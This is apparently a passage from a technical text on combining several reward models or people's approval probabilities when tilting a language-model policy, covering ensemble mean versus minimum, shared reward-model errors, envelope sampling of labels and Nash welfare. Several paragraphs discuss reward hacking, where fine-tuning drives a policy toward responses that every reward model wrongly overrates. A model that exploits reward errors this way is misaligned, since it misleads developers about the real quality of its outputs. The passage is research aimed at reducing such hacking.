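At $\beta = 0.5$, the Gaussian approximation gives −7, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation as a default, because one can estimate little about a distribution beyond its mean and variance from a small ensemble. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Their account is purely theoretical.

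The log-sigmoid allows a milder answer. The probability that a judge would approve an uncertain response is the average of the models' probabilities. This is 82% for D and 88% for C, so at $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is 0.93. The eight models that rate D highly can't put it far ahead because none of their probabilities exceeds 1.

All of these nonlinear rules need a reference point, as a single transformed reward does. The offsets of different reward models cancel in a mean. Under the minimum, a model whose scores are 10 points lower than the others' on some prompt would be the lowest for nearly every response, and the other models would have almost no influence. Developers therefore need to centre each model's scores before combining them. Pessimism has no effect when every response is equally uncertain, because it subtracts the same amount from all of them.

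The choice between the mean and the minimum depends on what errors the models make. If one model in five overrates a response by 20 points, the mean rises by 4, and at $\beta = 1$ the response's odds rise 55-fold. That error doesn't raise the minimum, but under the minimum a single model can suppress a good response by wrongly giving it a low score.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that when the rewards from $n$ models are averaged, the average true reward of the tilted policy approaches the ideal at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so using four times as many models halves their bound on the shortfall. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent and average to zero.

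The members of real ensembles often share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that fine-tuning can move a policy towards responses that every member overrates in the same way. The members then agree, so the minimum score is as wrong as the mean. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among an ensemble's members was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors, partly because the members came from the same language model.

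*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a different kind of penalty when choosing among sampled responses. The penalty is based on an uncertainty estimate that is meant to be small for responses typical of the policy and large for unusual ones. This could help with errors that all the reward models share, but it could also penalise an unusually good answer.

### Labelling the responses that matter

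Developers can also reduce the uncertainty before they tilt. Dandapanthula and colleagues study how to use a limited number of expert labels to correct an automated judge. Labelling ordinary responses from the base policy is unlikely to uncover a flaw that is rare now but would become common after a strong tilt.

Their method, envelope sampling, starts from a set of rewards close to the judge's. For each response, it finds the highest probability assigned by any of these rewards' tilted policies, then samples responses for labelling in proportion to that probability. It doesn't supply an effective reward, so developers still have to correct the judge with the labels and then train on the corrected reward.

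The paper works out a simple case with one good response and $K$ bad ones that the judge overrates, where each label corrects the judge only on the labelled response. Suppose $K$ is 100 and the base policy produces a bad response once in 1,000 times. Under a strong enough tilt, the paper's formulas imply that about 1,500 envelope labels correct all the errors with 95% probability. With 70,000 labels on ordinary responses, there is a 95% chance that at least a tenth of the new policy's output is still bad. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, envelope samples also reduced reward hacking where samples from the base model did not. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which developers usually can't check.

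### When the criteria are different people

Each criterion can also represent a person, with $p_i$ as the chance that person $i$ would prefer a response to the reference. Wang and colleagues aim to satisfy every property, and they distinguish this goal from work by Bakker and colleagues, who adapted social welfare schemes (rules for weighing people's interests against each other) to groups that disagree.

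Suppose nine people share one view and a tenth person holds another. The base policy gives one of three responses, each equally likely. The first has a 95% chance of approval from each of the nine and a 1% chance from the tenth. The second reverses these chances. The third is a compromise with a 70% chance of approval from each of the ten.

| Rule, with β = 1 | Majority's response | Compromise | Minority's response |
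|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person approves | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| A random person approves | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Everyone approves, judging independently | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| The least satisfied person approves | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Under the "at least one" rule, a response is acceptable if anyone likes it. The random-person rule is like drawing a name and answering to suit that person, so the policy still gives the minority's response at a low rate. A small $\beta$ prevents this, because the policy then concentrates on the response with the highest average approval, which is the majority's.

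Requiring everyone's approval favours the compromise but doesn't guarantee it. If the tenth person would approve the majority's response 5% of the time instead of 1%, that response becomes slightly favoured. The effect also gets stronger as the group grows. At the original 1%, a group of ten multiplies the odds of the compromise over the majority's response by 4.5, and a group of a hundred in the same proportions multiplies them by about 3 million. Dividing the sum of logs by the number of people removes this dependence on group size.

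The minimum protects the least satisfied person most, but one person who dislikes everything can stop it from distinguishing between responses. If an eleventh person would approve each of the three responses only 1% of the time, all three have the same minimum and the policy stays the same as the base policy. In a sum of logs, that person's term is the same for every response, so it cancels.

A sum of logs may look like Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities that economists use to balance fairness against total benefit. The difference is the earlier one between applying a function to averages and applying it to each response:

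$$\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[p_i(x,y)] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_i \log p_i(x,y)\Big]$$

The first expression is Nash welfare over average outcomes, and the second is the sum of logs for each response. For example, two one-sided responses might each have a 95% chance of approval from one person and 1% from another, with each response favoring a different person. Alternating between the responses gives each person an average of 48%, while a compromise might give each only 40%. Leaving out the KL penalty, Nash welfare is therefore higher for alternating. The sum of logs is higher for the compromise, which scores −1.8, than for either one-sided response, which scores −4.7.

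Nash welfare depends only on averages, so its target policy is again tilted by a weighted sum, in this case of approval probabilities. Each person's weight is one divided by their average approval, so people who rarely get what they want count for more. Pleasing different people in turn can be fair if they each see many answers, but not if they each ask one important question.
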